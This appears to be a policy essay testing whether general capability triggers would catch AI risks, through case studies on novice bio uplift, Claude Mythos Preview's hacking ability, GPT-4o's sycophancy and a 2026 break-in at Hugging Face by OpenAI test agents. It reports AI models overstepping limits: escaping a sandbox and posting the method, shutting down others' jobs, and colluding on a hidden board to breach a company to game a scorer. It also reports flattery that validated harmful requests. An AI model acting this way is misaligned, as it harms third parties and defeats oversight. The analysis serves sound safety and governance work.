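Company policies focus on a different biological danger, a chat model that helps a beginner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the policies of the Forum's members have nearly the same core threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise obtain, make or use biological weapons.

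By early 2025, test scores suggested that models might be close to this threshold. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering an expert's question is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of help directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to chat models and the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The chat models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

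Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI made more progress at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial provides little evidence that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists.

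Experts had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report that respondents forecast a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

### Why the models helped so little

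Beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used AI on computer-based tasks, including a virology test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that they scored 28% on that test, compared with 22% for experts without AI and 55–61% for the latest models alone. The comparison is loose because the models were not all the same, but the novices seem to have got much less from AI than it could offer. In the laboratory trial, people who used the chat models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

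Lack of hands-on skill was probably another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than the trial first suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed one of the tasks using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many of the failures that looked like poor laboratory technique were therefore due to mistakes in planning.

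The chat models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but as of late November 2026 nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and warns that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

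### What a general trigger can still cover

*Deep Ignorance* shows that dangerous knowledge does not have to rise with general capability. The two have tended to rise together at least partly because developers train general models on huge collections of text that include dangerous facts. The result is some evidence for the "contingent" world, in which abilities rise together only because of developers' choices.

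However, developers can filter out a danger only if they know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as relevant to biological threats. If the facts behind an unlisted danger are somewhere in the training data, developers will probably leave them there, and more capable chat models will probably learn more of them. For general models, a general trigger therefore remains a reasonable guide to unlisted dangers that depend on knowledge.

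General capability is a poor guide to the risks of specialised models. METR's exception for models trained on chemical or biological data covers only those two fields. A broader rule could require developers to investigate any powerful model trained mainly on specialised scientific data from any field. This would flag many harmless models, so the rule would be suitable only as a filter.

The laboratory trial suggests that chat models can score highly on tests before they provide much practical help. A general trigger could prompt better safeguards during that delay, but nobody has measured how long it lasts, and the models in the trial are more than a year old.

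## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability

Specialised biological models can be dangerous with almost no general ability. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is better evidence for general triggers, because its hacking skill seems to have come from broad progress. But that skill also grew faster than anyone would have expected from the model's overall scores. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools.

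### Where the ability came from

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its hacking skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks at all. The claims differ because a model can learn a lot about security flaws from ordinary software work even if nobody wants it to hack. Outsiders can't check either claim without seeing the training data.

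Even the weaker claim supports the case for a general trigger. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw understands much of what an attacker needs to know, so a developer that improves a model's coding will probably improve its hacking too.

The result's implications for dangers that have little to do with coding are less clear. Anthropic has focused on coding for years, and hacking is closely related to coding, so the result fits both Epoch AI's "deep" world and its "contingent" one, in which abilities grow only where developers train for them.

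The model's biology results suggest that the jump was uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported better knowledge of biology but judged the overall risk from chemical and biological weapons to be about the same as before. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Experts thought the model was good at combining published work but poor at judging which plans were feasible. The model also did worse than two older Claude models on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. One large general improvement thus had very different effects on the dangers from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons, both of which are on nearly every company's list.

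### What the UK's AI Security Institute measured

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the main test was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI also has a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", based on the kind of network that controls industrial equipment. It later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported those results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

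| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "The Last Ones": average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | – | 22 | – |
| "Cooling Tower": completed in 10 attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six takeovers could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed the second simulation, which no model had done before, so it was probably stronger. Epoch AI thinks some of the public argument about the model arose because people were comparing different versions under the same name. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April was clearly better. A rule that required one test per model name could have missed the improvement.

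Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic published, found that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer used for testing).

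AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, using shorter, self-contained tasks and a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends.

The size of the jump is hard to express as a number. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. A model that improved on it at the February rate would have reached about 40 minutes by April:

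**16 × 2^(6.25 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 40**

Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, though each was estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't put an upper limit on the model's true horizon. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed only a handful of people on them. AISI had also limited how much text the model could process per task, because without the limit the leading models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

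METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's software time horizon, "at least 16 hours", because the model had reached the limit of what its tests could measure. Specialised tests are more relevant than general ones, but models reach their limits just as quickly.

### Near trend overall, far ahead in hacking

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were making too much of METR's figure. He pointed out that it covers only software and requires only a 50% success rate. He added that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

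The evidence for that last claim is thin. Marcus relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, who had apparently converted Anthropic's own figures to Epoch AI's scale. Todd noted that Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, and in September 2026 the model was still not on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. The top score on Epoch AI's scale had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model exactly on trend in early April 2026 would score about 159. Claude Fable 5, which came out on the same day in June as Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, scored 162.5. That is close to the trend for June, but it is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview.

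Anthropic later got a different result with its own version of the index, which put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of roughly five months (5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). Anthropic warned that the uncertainty was large, because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model's strengths look bigger or smaller.

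Epoch AI's separate hacking index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The evidence doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking for its general level. It was if Marcus is right about the overall score, but if Anthropic's figures are a better guide, it was ahead in many fields and only somewhat further ahead in hacking.

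A large lead in one field can barely change an overall score. Suppose an index is a simple average that rises by 14 points a year, and hacking makes up a tenth of it. A model that was seven months ahead in hacking and on trend in everything else would be about 8 points above trend in hacking (14 × 7 ÷ 12), but only 0.8 points above trend overall, or about three weeks ahead. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is nearly six points wide, which would easily hide a difference that small. The real index isn't a simple average, but hacking tests are a small part of it too.

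A trigger fires when a model's score reaches a set level, even if the model is not ahead of trend. If a regulator had set one at 158, GPT-5.4 Pro would have crossed it in March with 158.6, and Mythos Preview would probably have crossed it in April. The trigger would have worked as a filter, because both models would have gone to evaluators in time. But if the regulator had also used it to decide which models to hold back, it would have treated both the same as GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 two weeks later. Only hacking tests could give a reason to restrict one of the three and sell the others.

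Even "hacking" is too broad for some purposes, because an attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop a way to exploit it. Epoch AI found a clear jump in the second skill. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later version of the test, although nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

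The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that earlier AI tools had already scanned.

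### What led Anthropic to restrict the model

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable overall, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. No preset score required the review, so it was not quite a trigger, but it is the closest thing to a catch-all in this case.

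The model passed, and Anthropic made it available internally on 24 February. The company then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester told the model to escape from a sandbox. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one job, and it also shut down similar jobs belonging to other people.

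Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated tests were poor imitations of the long sessions on networked computers where the incidents happened. The general warning came early enough, but a one-day review did not find the problem.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also came into play. The company compared the recent slope of its index with the earlier slope and found that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it split the data. A doubling was one sign that the threshold might have been crossed. Anthropic decided that it had not been, for four reasons:

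- staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research done without much help from AI;
- any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models;
- employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that benefit, partly because experiments need compute;
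- early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when the company checked them.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic said it was also the hardest to support in public because the research was confidential. In any case, crossing this threshold would not have shown that hacking was the danger.

Tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability led to the decision to restrict its release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons. The researchers were most concerned that it could combine several steps into a complete attack.

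Knowing the specific danger also helped Anthropic decide how to respond. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under terms that limited them to security work. The programme, called Project Glasswing, also included $4 million in donations to open-source projects. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for hacking but did not let the classifiers block requests, so that trusted defenders could do their work. With only a high general score, Anthropic could have delayed the model or guarded its weights, but it would not have known whose software to fix.

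### Hacking in the companies' policies

Anthropic's main safety policy required none of this. Neither the 2025 version nor the versions in force in April and July 2026 had a threshold specifically for hacking. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available did not stem from the policy.

Anthropic therefore judged catastrophic risk to be low under its policy and still held the model back because of a danger for which the policy set no threshold. These judgements are compatible because the policy addresses the most extreme harms, such as existential threats. But Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

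The hacking tests did not depend on a threshold either. Anthropic had long run its own hacking tests, and it gave the model to outside groups to test for the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names. A list of risk domains can therefore be useful even without preset thresholds, provided that someone acts on the test results.

OpenAI's framework does set levels for hacking. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model in this area in February 2026, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. It limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that between those dates OpenAI also kept a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. The framework's levels commit OpenAI in advance to act on any model that reaches them, and outsiders can ask whether it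 has kept its word.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but he objected that a private company with limited staff and money was deciding on its own which critical infrastructure to defend first. He wrote that the company would miss things, and that if the software it missed ran a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. A written threshold would make the decision more predictable, but the company would still be the one making it.

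Restricting one model also helps for only a limited time. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on AISI's hacking tests. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the 4-to-7-month gap holds, downloadable models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though they could take longer because it is so far ahead of trend. A general trigger that fired a few months before the hacking tests could add to that time, but only if someone used it to look for the right danger.

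## GPT-4o's flattery and harms that grow with use

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more harmful without making it noticeably more capable, whereas Claude Mythos Preview became more dangerous as it became more capable. The update made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

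### How the update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the GPT-4o update. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

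The updated model complimented people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied.

The fault came from post-training, in which OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

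A small change in weights can do this. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Moving a tenth of the weight is enough to make training favour flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

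### What the tests found

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than with people whom ChatGPT might encourage to make bad decisions.

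OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers had done roughly the kind of open-ended testing that a catch-all is supposed to prompt, but no rule required OpenAI to investigate what they had noticed before the release.

### Whether the list of severe risks covered it

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, nine days before the release began. Keeping it might not have helped, because a test of how well a model changes people's minds could easily miss a model that agrees with what they already think.

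The framework also covered an incremental update only if it brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, and OpenAI has never suggested that this update did. The company said it would continue to study emotional well-being outside the framework.

OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework does list harmful manipulation, but its definition mainly covers coordinated campaigns such as influence operations and election interference, and GPT-4o's flattery was not part of one. OpenAI also calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them for manipulation beforehand.

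### Whether a general measure would have moved

No source gives GPT-4o's training compute, index score or time horizon just before and after the update, so the table is an inference from what OpenAI changed.

| Measure | Probable effect of the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A very small rise | Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute of the main run |
| Capability index | Little change | Benchmarks mostly reward correct answers, and OpenAI reported no jump in ability |
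| Time horizon | Little change | Long software tasks don't test whether a model flatters people |
| AI research automation | No visible change | The update was meant to improve ChatGPT's personality and usefulness |

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on a test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on a test of emotional reliance. Accuracy on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%.

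OpenAI built the two behaviour tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the gains exaggerate the improvement in ordinary conversations. SimpleQA is also only one benchmark. Even so, a model's treatment of vulnerable people improved a great deal while its factual knowledge hardly changed, and another update could make that treatment much worse with just as little change in factual knowledge.

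The first condition for a useful catch-all is that the hazard rises with general capability, and this update therefore fails it. The condition may hold loosely across models, since Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. But that pattern would not have helped anyone choose between two versions of GPT-4o.

A trigger based on a rise in capability would probably not have fired at all. One set at a fixed level of capability might have fired when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the harm, but this would have helped only if the resulting duties also applied to later updates. By the time of the harm, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so checking each one would have been burdensome but manageable.

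The duties would also have had to require developers to look for unexpected behaviour and act on what they found. More tests for weapons and hacking would not have detected the flattery. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. These changes would probably do more against a similar fault than any of the four general measures.

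### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Six months after the episode, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and used a system to flag ChatGPT conversations. The Decoder converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

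| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | About 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | About 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people in a million show a sign. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 wrongly. It would report a rate of 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, and more than two in five of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI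 acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Mental illness is common, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many mentally ill users. OpenAI did not compare these users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, and the figures come from long after it withdrew the April update, so they cannot measure that update's effect.

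The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emerging evidence that chatbots may worsen existing problems, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites an Associated Press report on seven lawsuits that allege ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions.

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard tests for new models. Clinicians who compared responses in difficult conversations judged that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is.

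### What experiments have shown

The best evidence of a causal effect concerns people's judgement rather than mental illness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong, and whom the forum had voted were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

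The researchers then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

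Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, sycophancy very probably caused these differences. But they measured what people said straight after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. The result also helps explain why OpenAI's user trial was so misleading. If people prefer the chatbot that impairs their judgement, asking which one they like will favour the wrong version.

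Evidence about loneliness and dependence is weaker:

- In a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises, the assigned type of chatbot use made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the study had no group that avoided chatbots altogether.
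- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the gradual effect that its title describes, which a measure of loneliness could miss.

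Trials of three or four weeks with a few hundred people are also too small to detect a severe reaction that affects one person in a thousand. A trial with 183 participants would most likely include no cases.

### Counting users instead of measuring capability

A rare harm can still affect many people. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would probably harm nobody in a product with 5,000 users, but about 5,000 people in one with 500 million. This is the basic argument for a trigger based on reach, meaning how many people use a model.

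The AI Act already allows for a trigger based on use. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider how many users a model has and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, part of the same Joint Research Centre collection as the benchmark index, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how to use reach in practice. They were mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely affect each user, but the effects can add up across millions of people, even if the model is not especially capable. They do not discuss GPT-4o, but the same reasoning fits sycophancy.

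They would have every company that offers a model to more than a certain number of people, probably in the thousands, report how many users it has each month. Regulators would add up the figures for each model and apply the trigger only to the most popular, probably those with millions of users. Most companies already track these numbers. Downloads, news coverage and surveys would be poor substitutes, partly because few people know which version of a model they are using.

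A user count is available only after release. GPT-4o's faulty update was available for less than a week, so a monthly report could easily have arrived after OpenAI had withdrawn it. This drawback matters most for new products, because a company updating an existing one already knows roughly how many people will receive the change. A regulator could require slower releases and broader behaviour tests for any product above the user threshold, which ChatGPT would have passed long before April 2025.

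Reach also doesn't help predict what might go wrong, and the rule would cover nearly every change to a popular chatbot. Röttger and colleagues warn that the rule could burden more companies, strain regulators and draw attention away from the dangers of the most capable models. They leave open whether it would be worth these drawbacks.

### Whether this is a fair test

Defenders of general capability triggers, such as compute thresholds, can reply that the triggers were meant for catastrophes, so missing flattery is not a flaw in them. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for the most severe harms and handles lesser ones elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues themselves write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", though they think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already.

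The reply works well for OpenAI's framework but less well for the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health. It also depends on somebody else dealing with the smaller harms, and in April 2025 OpenAI's other checks failed too. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the rule that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He worried that a company following this rule would put off addressing a danger until it was too late.

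OpenAI could reverse the April update in about a day, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a pathogen. But the company could do so only because the fault was obvious within a weekend. A change that made people slightly more dependent each month would be much harder to notice, even if it were just as easy to reverse.

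## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

GPT-4o's flattery reached the public through an ordinary product update, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did harm while the company was still testing them. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, and hundreds of copies of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's list of dangers included hacking, but not the possibility that copies of its own models might organise themselves during a test.

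### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In early July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. Most of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

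OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

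The trouble had started two months earlier. The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left notes for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
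| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The next day, it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
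| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | It told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew the intruder was an AI agent system but not which model powered it. By then, the agents had obtained passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

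The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. It says that when its incident-response leaders rebuilt the store, they did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They fixed the known software flaws and restarted the tests, and the agents found new flaws within about a day.

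### Why the agents did it

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also emphasises the search for solutions.

After examining the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers themselves. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

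Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents who were already active on the board joined quickly. Some ran experiments for others to learn from, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they went on to do the same through channels it had not approved.

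The account of motive is less certain than the counts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators said any important removals were marked.

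### What the policies named

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in force, and in May OpenAI (2026) had described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework lists hacking, and its entry on hacking mentions models that get around sandboxes or monitoring. OpenAI warned there that such models could compromise its ability to track every other risk if they could also work independently for long periods.

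The framework does not name large-scale coordination among a developer's own agents. Its closest entry is a Research Category for models that undermine safeguards, which includes "colluding with oversight models". The agents at Hugging Face colluded with one another, not with a model meant to supervise them. METR's comparison of twelve company policies also has no separate entry for such coordination. Four of those policies and the EU's Code of Practice list loss of control or something close to it. A broad reading of that term would cover what happened, but a developer that tests for loss of control one agent at a time could miss coordination among agents.

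The framework's rules for testing left a larger gap. At its "High" level for hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, pointed out that hacking was the only category with such a rule and said it was unclear whether the safeguards would be adequate. It is debatable whether running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as deployment. The framework also calls for testing models with the best available tools and very few refusals, to find out what an attacker could get out of them. That makes sense for measuring ability, but a dangerous model may then have the fewest restrictions while OpenAI is still finding out how dangerous it is.

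### What the general measures could have shown

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored highly on general measures, including METR's time horizon, and METR had reported in June that it often cheated. The research model has no public scores, but OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these measures seems to have led to extra safeguards for internal tests. OpenAI's framework had no trigger based on overall capability. Developers of models above the EU's compute threshold must assess risks and protect those models, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the threshold affected how the company isolated its hacking tests.

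Better safeguards might well have prevented the break-in. In early experiments afterward, OpenAI found that the instructions and tools it uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced both results itself, when it already knew what to look for. But neither safeguard depends on predicting that agents will build a message board, so a general trigger that applied such safeguards to every test of a highly capable model could have helped even though the danger was missing from the list.

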